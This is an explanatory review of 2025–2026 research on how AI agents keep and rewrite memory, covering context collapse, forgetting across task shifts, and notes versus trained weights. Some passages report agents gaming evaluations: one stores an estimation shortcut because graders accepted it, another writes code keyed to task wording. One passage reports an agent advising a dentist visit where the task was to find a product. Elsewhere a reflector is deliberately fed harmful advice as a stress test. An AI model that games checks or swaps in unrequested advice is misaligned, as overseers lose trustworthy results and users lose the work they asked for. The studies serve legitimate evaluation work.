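When a model has to rewrite a large body of text, it can compress the text into a much shorter summary and lose most of the information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and reports an example from a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the set of tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, the cheatsheet contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the cheatsheet in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the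 63.7% the agent scored with no cheatsheet.

They also describe a slower problem called brevity bias, the tendency of prompt optimizers to settle on short, generic instructions. In earlier research on generating software tests, optimizers kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which contains nothing about the code to be tested. Brevity bias might turn the expense agent's note "the finance form accepts dates only as year-month-day" into "check formats carefully", whereas a context collapse would erase most of the notes in one update.

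The AppWorld collapse is a single case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still improved the agent's average score on the full benchmark. Short instructions are also sometimes best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that HotpotQA needs little more than general advice on finding and combining evidence, and that one reusable rule may be enough for the number puzzle Game of 24.

### How ACE edits one item at a time

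Their own method, ACE (short for Agentic Context Engineering), is the list-based system that Vassilyev and colleagues used as a baseline. It divides the work among three components:

1. **Generator.** The agent attempts a task with the list in its context and marks which items helped or misled it.
2. **Reflector.** A model reads the trajectory and works out what went right or wrong. It can refine its lessons over several rounds.
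3. **Curator.** A model turns those lessons into a few new items.

Ordinary code then merges the new items into the list. Each item has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful. The code can therefore update one item without changing the rest. It also compares embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the list gets too long for the context.

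Most of ACE's benefit seems to depend on these small, incremental updates. On AppWorld's ordinary test tasks, ACE raised the agent's average score by 17.0 points with them but only 3.6 points without them.

### Learning with and without the right answers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. Some versions learned from a training set before the test, while others learned from the test tasks themselves, updating their notes after attempting each one. The AppWorld column averages four success rates. The finance column averages the scores on FiNER, which involves labeling items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and Formula, which involves financial calculations.

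| Method | When it learned | Saw correct answers? | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added lessons | Never | No | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | Yes | Not tested | 71.8% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9% | 65.4% |
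| ACE | During the test | Yes | Not tested | 76.6% |
| ACE | During the test | No | 59.5% | 72.9% |

Access to correct answers made little difference on AppWorld because the agent writes code, and the apps show whether it ran. ACE's 59.5% there isn't directly comparable with Dynamic Cheatsheet's score, because ACE had first learned from the training set. Without that step, ACE scored 56.1%, still higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet.

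When ACE learned during the finance tests without correct answers, its average score rose even though it got worse at labeling. Its score on the calculations rose from 67.5% to 78.5%, while its score on labeling fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Dynamic Cheatsheet's scores fell on both tests. A wrong label produces no error message, so ACE could store a mistaken lesson with nothing to contradict it. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when models try to correct their own answers.

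ACE tolerated occasional bad lessons better. In one experiment on FiNER, the researchers told the reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals. Harmful advice at every fifth step lowered the score from 78.3% to 76.1%. The score fell below the baseline only when every step produced harmful advice.

ACE's detailed list more than doubled the text that the agent read per task on AppWorld, though OpenAI's system for reusing recently processed text cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6% in one test. Ye and colleagues, who had a model revise its own method for organizing context, criticize additive methods like ACE for letting lists bloat because they include no step for reviewing and reorganizing the whole list. But having a model reorganize everything might cause the collapse that ACE is meant to prevent.

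### Failing problems it had already solved

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation under conditions that should have favored it. They generated ARC-style puzzles in which a solver has to work out which objects in a grid matter, such as the largest one, and what to do with them, such as changing their color. They picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 then went through these puzzles repeatedly and updated its lessons after each one. For every update, it could see a correct program for the puzzle.

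After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 problems (52.6%). The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the detailed results that is roughly the success rate. When the model instead consolidated all 19 solutions in one pass, it still solved 18.

The lessons help explain the drop. In one case, after ten rounds with 19 puzzles of six types, the memory contained a single entry, an instruction to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. This was a sensible procedure for the type of puzzle it came from. GPT-5.4 then faced a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one color. Without memory, it wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the entry in its context, it looked for a frame, erased the wrong objects and passed none.

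When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the 19-puzzle experiment ten times, the streamed version averaged 55.8% and the one-pass version 70.0%. The 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The one-pass version also no longer stayed near 100%, though part of that fall probably has nothing to do with memory. If researchers choose puzzles because a model solved them once, the model will fail some of them on another attempt.

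A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least five of ten attempts.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fairest measure of the harm is therefore the fall from 58.5% to 38.5%, which is smaller than a fall from 100% but still large. After one round, average accuracy had barely changed, yet the last column shows that GPT-5.4 never solved a third of the puzzles. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a puzzle with an even chance of success would go unsolved in ten attempts only about once in a thousand times. GPT-5.4 succeeded about 83% of the time on the other 22 puzzles, so the lessons apparently helped with some puzzles and blocked others, which an operator who watched only the average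 would have missed.

### More examples, longer runs and newer models

The decline also appeared on more practical tasks. On the simulated store WebShop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory to write procedures for GPT-5.4-mini from successful shopping trajectories. The agent completed 64% of 50 new tasks with procedures from eight examples, but only 20% with procedures from 128, the same as with no memory. The success rate rose after the researchers removed one faulty procedure that had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

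A good starting memory didn't prevent the problem. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons for household tasks, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then kept updating them from the same trajectories. The lessons became less useful to all three models that read them. The test doesn't separate the effect of repeated updates from that of a weaker writer, but it suggests that leaving memory upkeep to a cheaper model is risky.

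Stronger models with more freedom also had problems. In another test, four newer models managed their own memory through a coding agent called OpenCode, with reasoning set to the maximum. They could inspect, revise and delete anything in memory. The researchers tested each model on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 updates.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
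| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models fell from their best score. According to a caption in the paper, every model ended at or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it. Each point in the table equals half a puzzle, so GPT-5.5's early improvement was one puzzle and DeepSeek's final loss was five. As with SkillOpt's edits, the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, which could account for some of the decline. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the 22-point drops of GLM and DeepSeek than for Claude's 10-point drop.

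The same caution applies to a test of seven published memory systems, which measured how far each had fallen from its peak by step 400. This measure can't be negative, so it can't show whether a system kept improving. Some falls were still very large. On AppWorld, ACE ended 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Keeping items separate may protect a list from sudden collapse, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that the list stays useful.

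Long contexts can't account for the decline either, since adding unsolved puzzles until the context reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran GEPA on an agent whose memory had already deteriorated, which raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. GEPA did this largely by adding instructions for the solver to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

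### Where the lessons go wrong

One of the three causes Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify is that the model groups unrelated experiences together before drawing a lesson from them. When it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles that followed different rules. Given time, it could tell the types apart. When it was free to choose what to keep, it stored examples of all six types, but only after 71 steps and 568 puzzles. Sorting the experiences by type before consolidating them produced better lessons.

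Another cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. Suppose the expense agent shortens its note to "convert dates to year-month-day before submitting". The note no longer mentions the finance form, so the agent may also follow it when booking train tickets. In the household tasks, lessons about putting an object somewhere interfered with tasks that required cleaning the object first.

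The last cause is overfitting. When the model repeatedly worked on puzzles of one type, its lessons came to describe those particular puzzles. It could still solve exact repeats but did badly on simple variations. An agent can make its lessons too general or too specific, depending on how varied its recent work has been.

A further experiment tested which part of an update causes the damage. GPT-5.4 worked through the same 400 puzzles under different rules about how it could change its memory after each one.

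| What GPT-5.4 could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% without any memory, so 400 updates of ordinary consolidation had helped it little. Letting it delete lessons but not rewrite them raised the score by 20.8 points. When it could only add lessons, hiding the earlier ones raised the score by 20 points, presumably because mistakes in old lessons could no longer influence new ones. The model still did worse than it did with the solved puzzles themselves, so some information was lost when it first wrote a lesson.

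Hiding earlier lessons is impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it isn't shown. With eight puzzles per update, its memory grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context. It also scored slightly lower than the version that was shown its earlier lessons. Deleting lessons worked better, improving accuracy and keeping the memory smaller. This suggests that an agent should remove a bad lesson instead of rewording it.

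### Raw trajectories or rewritten lessons?

Keeping solved puzzles scored high, so agents may not need general lessons at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this on 48 household tasks in AlfWorld by giving agents either stored trajectories or the lessons that three memory systems drew from them. They ran the comparison four times.

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
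| Nothing | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All the trajectories | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| 16 of the trajectories | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| ACE's lessons | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory's procedures | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes | 57.1% | 48.2% |

Even 16 trajectories did at least as well as any of the lessons. ExpeL's results on AlfWorld were in the same direction, though the margin was smaller.

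However, the trajectories in this comparison weren't completely raw, because GPT-5.4 had already turned each one into a short description, a cleaned-up record of the actions and some guidelines. The AlfWorld results therefore show how much performance drops when lessons are merged across trajectories, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of summarizing each trajectory separately. In the puzzle experiments, which come closer to a pure test, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% with the original programs in its context and 70.4% with examples written in ordinary language.

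On AppWorld, lessons sometimes worked better than trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with any selection of trajectories. GPT-5.4-mini did better with trajectories, completing 59% of tasks with all of them and 52% with ACE's lessons. AppWorld tasks depend on many rules about how each app works. An agent can read such a rule directly in ACE's lists but has to infer it from trajectories.

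Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let agents choose between keeping solved puzzles and consolidating them, and the agents mostly kept them. When the puzzles were removed and only the written lessons remained, accuracy fell back to the no-memory level. Agents that could not write lessons did as well as those that could. In the ten-run tests, agents with a choice scored about the same as those forced to consolidate (49.0% and 43.2% at one puzzle per update, with the order reversed at eight). This differs from the abstract, which reports that agents with a choice were twice as accurate. Having the original examples in the context probably matters more than the choice.

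### Why an agent can't just keep everything

Trajectories accumulate for as long as an agent works, but its context has a fixed size. In one of the length tests, 400 solved puzzles took up about 250,000 tokens, so a million-token context would hold roughly 1,600. The record of a long office task can be far longer than a puzzle. More examples also stop helping at some point. Tripling the solved puzzles from 400 to 1,200 changed GPT-5.5's accuracy from 61.0% to 59.2%, a difference well within the noise.

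The harness could store everything and retrieve only the most similar trajectories. This would save space, but the agent would then depend on the search finding the right ones. It can also be hard to tell from a trajectory which details matter. The record of a restaurant claim shows the agent typing 2026-03-04, but not whether that format applies to restaurant claims, the finance system or every form the company uses. Ye and colleagues likewise argue that stored cases preserve detail but generalize poorly. An agent needs some form of general lesson to combine what it learned from several tasks, or to handle a task that resembles none of them.

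A reasonable compromise is to keep the trajectories outside the context as evidence and write lessons from them less often. When GPT-5.4 consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, its accuracy after the full stream was 59.0% instead of 43.2%. It had more examples of each type to compare, and with fewer updates, its mistakes had fewer chances to compound. That was still well below the 76.6% it scored with the original solutions.

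*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory that records how many times the agent has independently arrived at each lesson. It preserves that count when it merges lessons, so the count still shows whether a lesson came from one odd episode or has a lot of evidence behind it. The paper supports the warning about brevity bias and context collapse but makes an exception for weak models, which need less text, so the most detailed memory may not suit every model.

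The original records also help people find out why an agent went wrong. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that stores a user's preference correctly, overwrites it in a faulty update and gives a wrong answer much later. They collected 160 failures from four memory systems and recorded which operations had read or changed each piece of text. Even with those records and the correct answer to each question, their best method, using GPT-5.4, identified the operation responsible in only 46% of cases. When given the whole log at once, GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed 19% of the failures.

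## Do the gains survive repeated runs and changing tasks?

Repeatedly rewriting lessons can damage an agent's memory even when its tasks stay the same. In ordinary use, luck on early tasks may also lead an agent to learn different lessons on different runs, and its later tasks may differ from the ones it learned from. Most published results on web-browsing agents come from a single run through a fixed list of tasks, so they can't show how much either of these risks matters.

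### How ReasoningBank works

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that starts empty and grows as an agent works through a stream of tasks. Before each task, the harness compares embeddings to find the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, a model judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. A model then writes new lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and longer advice. The harness adds the new lessons to the memory without merging or rewriting the old ones.

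On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 46.5% to 49.7% when it learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Agent Workflow Memory, the earlier system that stores browsing procedures, learns only from attempts judged successful, and adding failures lowered its rate from 44.4% to 42.2%. The judge that decided whether attempts had succeeded was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts, but in simulations ReasoningBank did about equally well with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time.

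On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%.

### Three runs instead of one

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested both systems with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. They ran each experiment three times and told the model writing the lessons whether each attempt had really succeeded, so it didn't have to rely on a judge's guess.

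| Benchmark | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena: 812 web-browsing tasks | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena: 910 web tasks that also involve images | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA: 267 tasks in customer-management software | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23, so a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of experiments even if the memory had no effect. ReasoningBank may still have a small benefit, because it came out slightly ahead on all three benchmarks and three runs are enough to detect only fairly large effects. But the measured gain is much smaller than the 7.2 points Ouyang and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

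The newer agent may have had less to learn. On the same 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, it scored 55.3% without memory, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with ReasoningBank. The newer agent also had a better harness, so the newer model may not be the only reason for its high score. It still had room to improve, since people complete about 78% of WebArena tasks.

The results also varied more from run to run when the agents had memory. Ye, Li and colleagues divided the three benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks and compared both memory systems with the baseline on each group. The standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including 10 of the 12 for ReasoningBank. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation,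 so an increase in any one group means little, but the pattern across all the comparisons is stronger evidence.

Memory can have this effect because tasks that share a lesson tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent attempts n tasks, the variance of its average score from run to run is roughly:

variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here v is the typical variance of one task's result, and ρ is the average correlation between the results of two tasks. Without memory, ρ should be close to zero, so bad luck on some tasks mostly cancels out good luck on others. With 180 tasks, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 2.79 and the standard deviation by 1.67. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the standard deviation rose by about the same factor, from 1.98 to 3.34 points.

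### The easy start hidden in the task list

Researchers usually give agents the WebArena tasks in numerical order. Ye, Li and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent without memory in this order and found that the early tasks were easier. In two of the three task lists, the agent passed about 75% of the tasks at the start and less than 40% after about task 150. WebArena's creators may have written the simple tasks first. This order could help an agent with memory because it could collect sound procedures before reaching the hard tasks.

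When the researchers shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of 4.5. In one shuffled order, the agent scored 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, compared with 54.8% with no memory. Shuffling also hurt Agent Workflow Memory on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank was less sensitive to it. The researchers tried only two shuffled orders, so the average loss could be quite different with others.

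An operator who trains an agent on old tasks before deployment can put the easy ones first, but an agent that learns from live requests must handle them in the order they arrive.

### Lessons that recommended missing tools

Ye, Li and colleagues then read the stored lessons to find out what had gone wrong. The agent could act only through a web browser, but the instructions for the model writing the lessons didn't mention this. Its lessons often recommended using an API, which lets one program send requests directly to another, and the agent retrieved these lessons more and more often. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

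The agent learned one bad lesson from tasks it had passed. When a map website failed to load properly, it sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Some of these estimates counted as correct, so the agent stored the method and used it on later tasks. The earlier in a run the agent stored the formula, the more often it retrieved it, which may explain some of the variation between runs. Knowing the true result of each task didn't prevent the mistake, because the result showed only that the answer was accepted.

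The agent also had trouble with ambiguous tasks. In one, a customer wanted something to relieve jaw bruxism, or teeth grinding. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it advised the customer to see a dentist. After failing, it stored a lesson about collecting details from patients before giving medical advice.

The researchers tried three fixes. They showed the lesson writer the benchmark's grading rules after each task, told it which clicks and other actions had failed, and instructed it not to suggest APIs or user confirmation. Together, the fixes raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, but it stayed below the no-memory baseline in both. Ye, Li and colleagues calculate that the fixes recovered 31% of the loss. They probably measured the loss from ReasoningBank's higher score in the default order,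 because the fixes closed more than half of the gap to the no-memory baseline in the first shuffled order. Detailed grading rules would also be hard to supply for most real work.

### Tasks with something new to learn

Memory should help more when tasks depend on facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sets of tasks built around such facts. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns are reformatted, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

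The researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every question, then calculated:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, if the maximum score is 1 and a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Each result averages five runs, and the task order could differ between runs.

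| Model and memory | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes it maintains itself | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (automatically extracted memories) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (itemized lessons) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notes it maintains itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

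All 12 configurations in the study had positive gains, so learning from experience can survive repeated runs when the tasks have useful facts in common. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history clearly beat ACE but only tied with Mem0. It beat the notes with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notes had the larger gain, 9.4% against 6.2%. The longest task sequence described had at most 90 tasks, which makes keeping the full history easier than it would be over months of work.

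The gains were less reliable when the tasks changed. Asawa and colleagues measured how much each system's experience helped on the first task after a change, before the system could learn the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on that task. Agents also tended to keep mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

The *Continual Learning Exam*, which groups assignments into linked series of five, provides less evidence about retained knowledge. The researchers didn't run the same agents with their notes wiped before each series, a comparison they say would measure what the retained knowledge contributed. The best configuration, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it had feedback and a second try. With a second try allowed, the median pass rate fell from 62.5% on the first assignment to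 8.33% on the fifth. An agent can pass the fifth only after passing the other four, so the rate can fall without any forgetting. An agent with an independent 62.5% chance on each assignment would pass all five 9.5% of the time (0.625⁵).

### Four kinds of change

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested what agents forget when the kind of task changes. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 50 training tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, without telling it about the change. After each block, they froze the agent's text and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, running each task eight times.

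The study compared three methods. ReasoningBank retrieved a single past lesson for each task, and GEPA rewrote a section of the prompt. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the program that controls the agent. Meta-Harness keeps an edit only if it raises the score on validation tasks of the current kind. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting agent to the end of the stream, in percentage points, averaged over every kind of task in the stream.

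| What changed | Tasks, in order | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Queries on three different databases | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Requests with missing details, then complete requests | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, database queries | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Topic, domain and workflow in turn | Two databases, requests with missing details, complete requests | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

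Most of the agents improved on average, but there were large losses on some tasks. In the workflow test, the agent first had to learn to ask the user for missing details. With GEPA's prompt, it asked more often, in 29.8% of these tasks, and its accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The requests in the next block were complete, and asking lowered the score, so GEPA rewrote the prompt to make the agent act at once. The agent then asked for details in only 11.2% of the earlier tasks, and its improvement on them shrank to 2.5 points.

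ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but still lost 8.0 of the 12.5 points it had gained on requests with missing details. By the end, 52% of these requests retrieved a lesson from the complete requests. The two kinds of request used nearly the same words, so the embedding of a request was about as similar to those of the other kind as to those of its own, and requiring a closer match wouldn't have separated them.

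Lessons interfered less when the domains were far apart. In the domain test, ReasoningBank never retrieved a lesson from another domain once it had lessons from the current one, and it forgot nothing. GEPA also forgot nothing there, because it added new sections to its prompt and kept the old ones word for word. But when the longest stream moved from databases to user requests, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4.0-point gain on one database had disappeared by the end.

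Mixing the tasks didn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues evenly mixed the four kinds of task in the longest stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. Different rules still had to share the limited space in one prompt.

Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which methods that learn more also lose more. GEPA fits this pattern, with the largest average gain by the end of each block (6.2 points) and the largest average loss outside it (4.3 points). Meta-Harness fits less well because it learned less than ReasoningBank but lost slightly more. The loss measure ignores improvements, so random variation alone would register as losses, but the losses in the workflow test are too large to be explained this way.

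### From fixing bugs to writing tests

In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) found much worse losses when a system could edit an agent's harness. They started with a simple coding agent running on a frozen DeepSeek V4 Flash model. Two systems, Meta-Harness and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), analyzed the agent's trajectories and changed its prompt, tools and control code over several rounds.

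The agent first worked on 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. AHE raised its success rate from 82% to 96%, and Meta-Harness raised it to 94%. Both systems then adapted the agent to SWT-Bench, which asks for tests that expose a bug instead of code that fixes it. After five rounds, the agent's success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks had dropped to zero with AHE and about 2% with Meta-Harness.

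A single check could have caused nearly all of this loss. The harness had gained it while adapting to SWT-Bench, and it rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. Fixing a bug requires changing the source code, so the agent could no longer submit a valid fix. When the researchers added this check to the best bug-fixing harness, its success rate fell from 96% to zero.

Other changes did less damage. Adapting the agent to FeatureBench, where the task is to add features to existing software, lowered its SWE-bench success rate by 29% of its earlier level with AHE and by 66% with Meta-Harness. In a separate test, the researchers added only the FeatureBench workflow to the best bug-fixing harness. The workflow blocked commands such as pip and git and made the agent explore unnecessarily. The success rate fell to 66%, and the average task took more than three times as long.

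These figures come from one model and at most 50 tasks per benchmark. The systems also learned from the same tasks they were tested on, so the scores of 94% and 96% probably overstate how well the agent would do on new bugs. This overlap doesn't explain why its score fell to zero on tasks it had already solved.

The collapse depended on how the researchers presented the tasks. Every SWT-Bench task originally used the same wording, and in a run that kept it, Meta-Harness wrote code that recognized the wording and required tests for those tasks and source code for others. Zhao, Zhang and Li regarded this as a shortcut that wouldn't work elsewhere, so they reworded the tasks for the main experiment, and the distinction disappeared. An operator who can reliably label each task's type might therefore avoid much of the damage.

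### Can an agent with frozen weights forget?

In 1989, researchers found that training a neural network on new tasks could overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights prevents this overwriting, but an agent can still forget because its behavior also depends on its context and harness. For example, the bug-fixing agent had the same weights when it solved 96% of its tasks and when it solved none.

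Frozen weights make recovery easier. An operator who saves each version of the prompt, memory and harness can restore an earlier agent exactly, apart from the randomness in its output. But the operator first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and restoring an earlier version also removes whatever the agent has learned since.

Testing an update on earlier kinds of task before accepting it could catch many of these losses. In the workflow test, Meta-Harness checked edits only on current tasks, so it couldn't have detected harm to the previous kind. But testing on earlier tasks can't cover kinds that haven't arrived yet, so the skills that Cheng and colleagues tested this way could still do harm when the agent read them on every task. GEPA had the same problem in the longest stream that Chen and colleagues ran. After two blocks of database work, its prompt told the agent to explore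 before acting. This lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on requests with missing details, which the agent hadn't yet trained on.

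## Do written lessons carry over to new tasks as trained weights do?

Agents with frozen weights often lose what they learned when their tasks change, but the studies that found this didn't compare them with trained models. The comparison between GEPA and GRPO included training, but it mostly tested each method on the kind of task it had learned from. Lenton and colleagues ran a fairer test with their stream of ARC puzzles, using the same experience to write notes and to train weights, then trying both on unfamiliar tasks.

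### The same puzzles for notes and weights

Each of the stream's 25 rules recurs with new grids. For each puzzle, the learner sees a label for the rule and a grid to transform. It can submit an answer, which the benchmark marks only as correct or incorrect, or ask for a demonstration, which is another grid with its solution. The learner loses one point for each wrong answer and each demonstration, with a limit of eight of each. If it never solves the puzzle, it loses all 16 points, so it never loses fewer points by failing than by asking for help. An agent that asks for two demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then succeeds loses 3 of the 16 points, or 18.75%.

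After the stream, the frozen learner takes two tests of 100 puzzles, one on familiar rules to measure memorization and one on unfamiliar rules to measure generalization. The score is again the proportional reduction in budget use compared with a copy that kept nothing. For example, a trained version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B used 60.4% of the budget on unfamiliar rules, while the untrained version used 84.7%, so its score was (84.7 − 60.4) / 84.7, or 0.29.

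The researchers trained Qwen with DAgger, an imitation learning method. Qwen plays each puzzle, and a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, writes the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen reached. Training then makes Qwen more likely to give those replies. Only GLM is given a page of advice on how to play.

Other agents kept notes instead, using the same harness, prime-agent. Some also received expert guidance to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. In further runs, GLM played the stream and Qwen took the tests with GLM's notes.

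| Model taking the tests | What it kept from the stream | Share saved, familiar rules | Share saved, unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM's notes, with expert guidance for both models | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All of GLM's saved files, placed in the context | 0.64 | 0.02 |
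| Qwen3.5-9B | Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes, over three runs | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The most informative comparison is between Qwen with all of GLM's files and Qwen with trained weights. Qwen had all the files, about 89,000 tokens, in its context for every request, so search errors couldn't have kept it from seeing them. The files helped with familiar rules about as much as training did but made no measurable difference on unfamiliar ones.

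The paper's main text concludes that no agent with notes generalized measurably, but its appendix reports a small exception. After many extra test runs, GLM's unguided notes showed a saving of 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.12. Guided GLM showed a similar saving, but that figure comes from fewer tests and its interval includes zero.

Another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. With expert guidance, its notes saved 0.66 on familiar rules and −0.01 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't train a model on these puzzles.

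### What the training taught

Qwen's improvement came partly from learning to use the harness. Before training, it solved only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in prime-agent, compared with 31 in a simple loop without tools. It often failed in prime-agent because its replies contained no action that the harness could read. After training, it solved between 47 and 52. Measured against the simple loop, which used about 73% of the budget, the trained model's saving shrinks from 0.29 to about 0.17, which is still a real improvement at solving new puzzles.

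GLM's page of advice also helped, but Qwen gained less from reading it than from training on replies from a model that had read it. When Lenton and colleagues gave the page to untrained Qwen, the model solved 22 to 33 of the unfamiliar puzzles and saved 0.09. Training saved a further 0.19. The training data contained about 21,000 examples of what to do in situations that Qwen had reached, whereas the page contained only instructions.

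The researchers also tried to get more general lessons from GLM by asking it to write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unfamiliar ones. They put the letter in Qwen's instructions, and Qwen saved 0.25 on familiar rules and −0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

In another experiment, they told GLM to build its programs from small functions that other puzzles could reuse. GLM ended with 75 functions and 25 programs, but 21 of the programs just called a function that contained the entire solution, and only one function was used by two programs. GLM had put its code into functions as instructed, but it hadn't found what the puzzles had in common.

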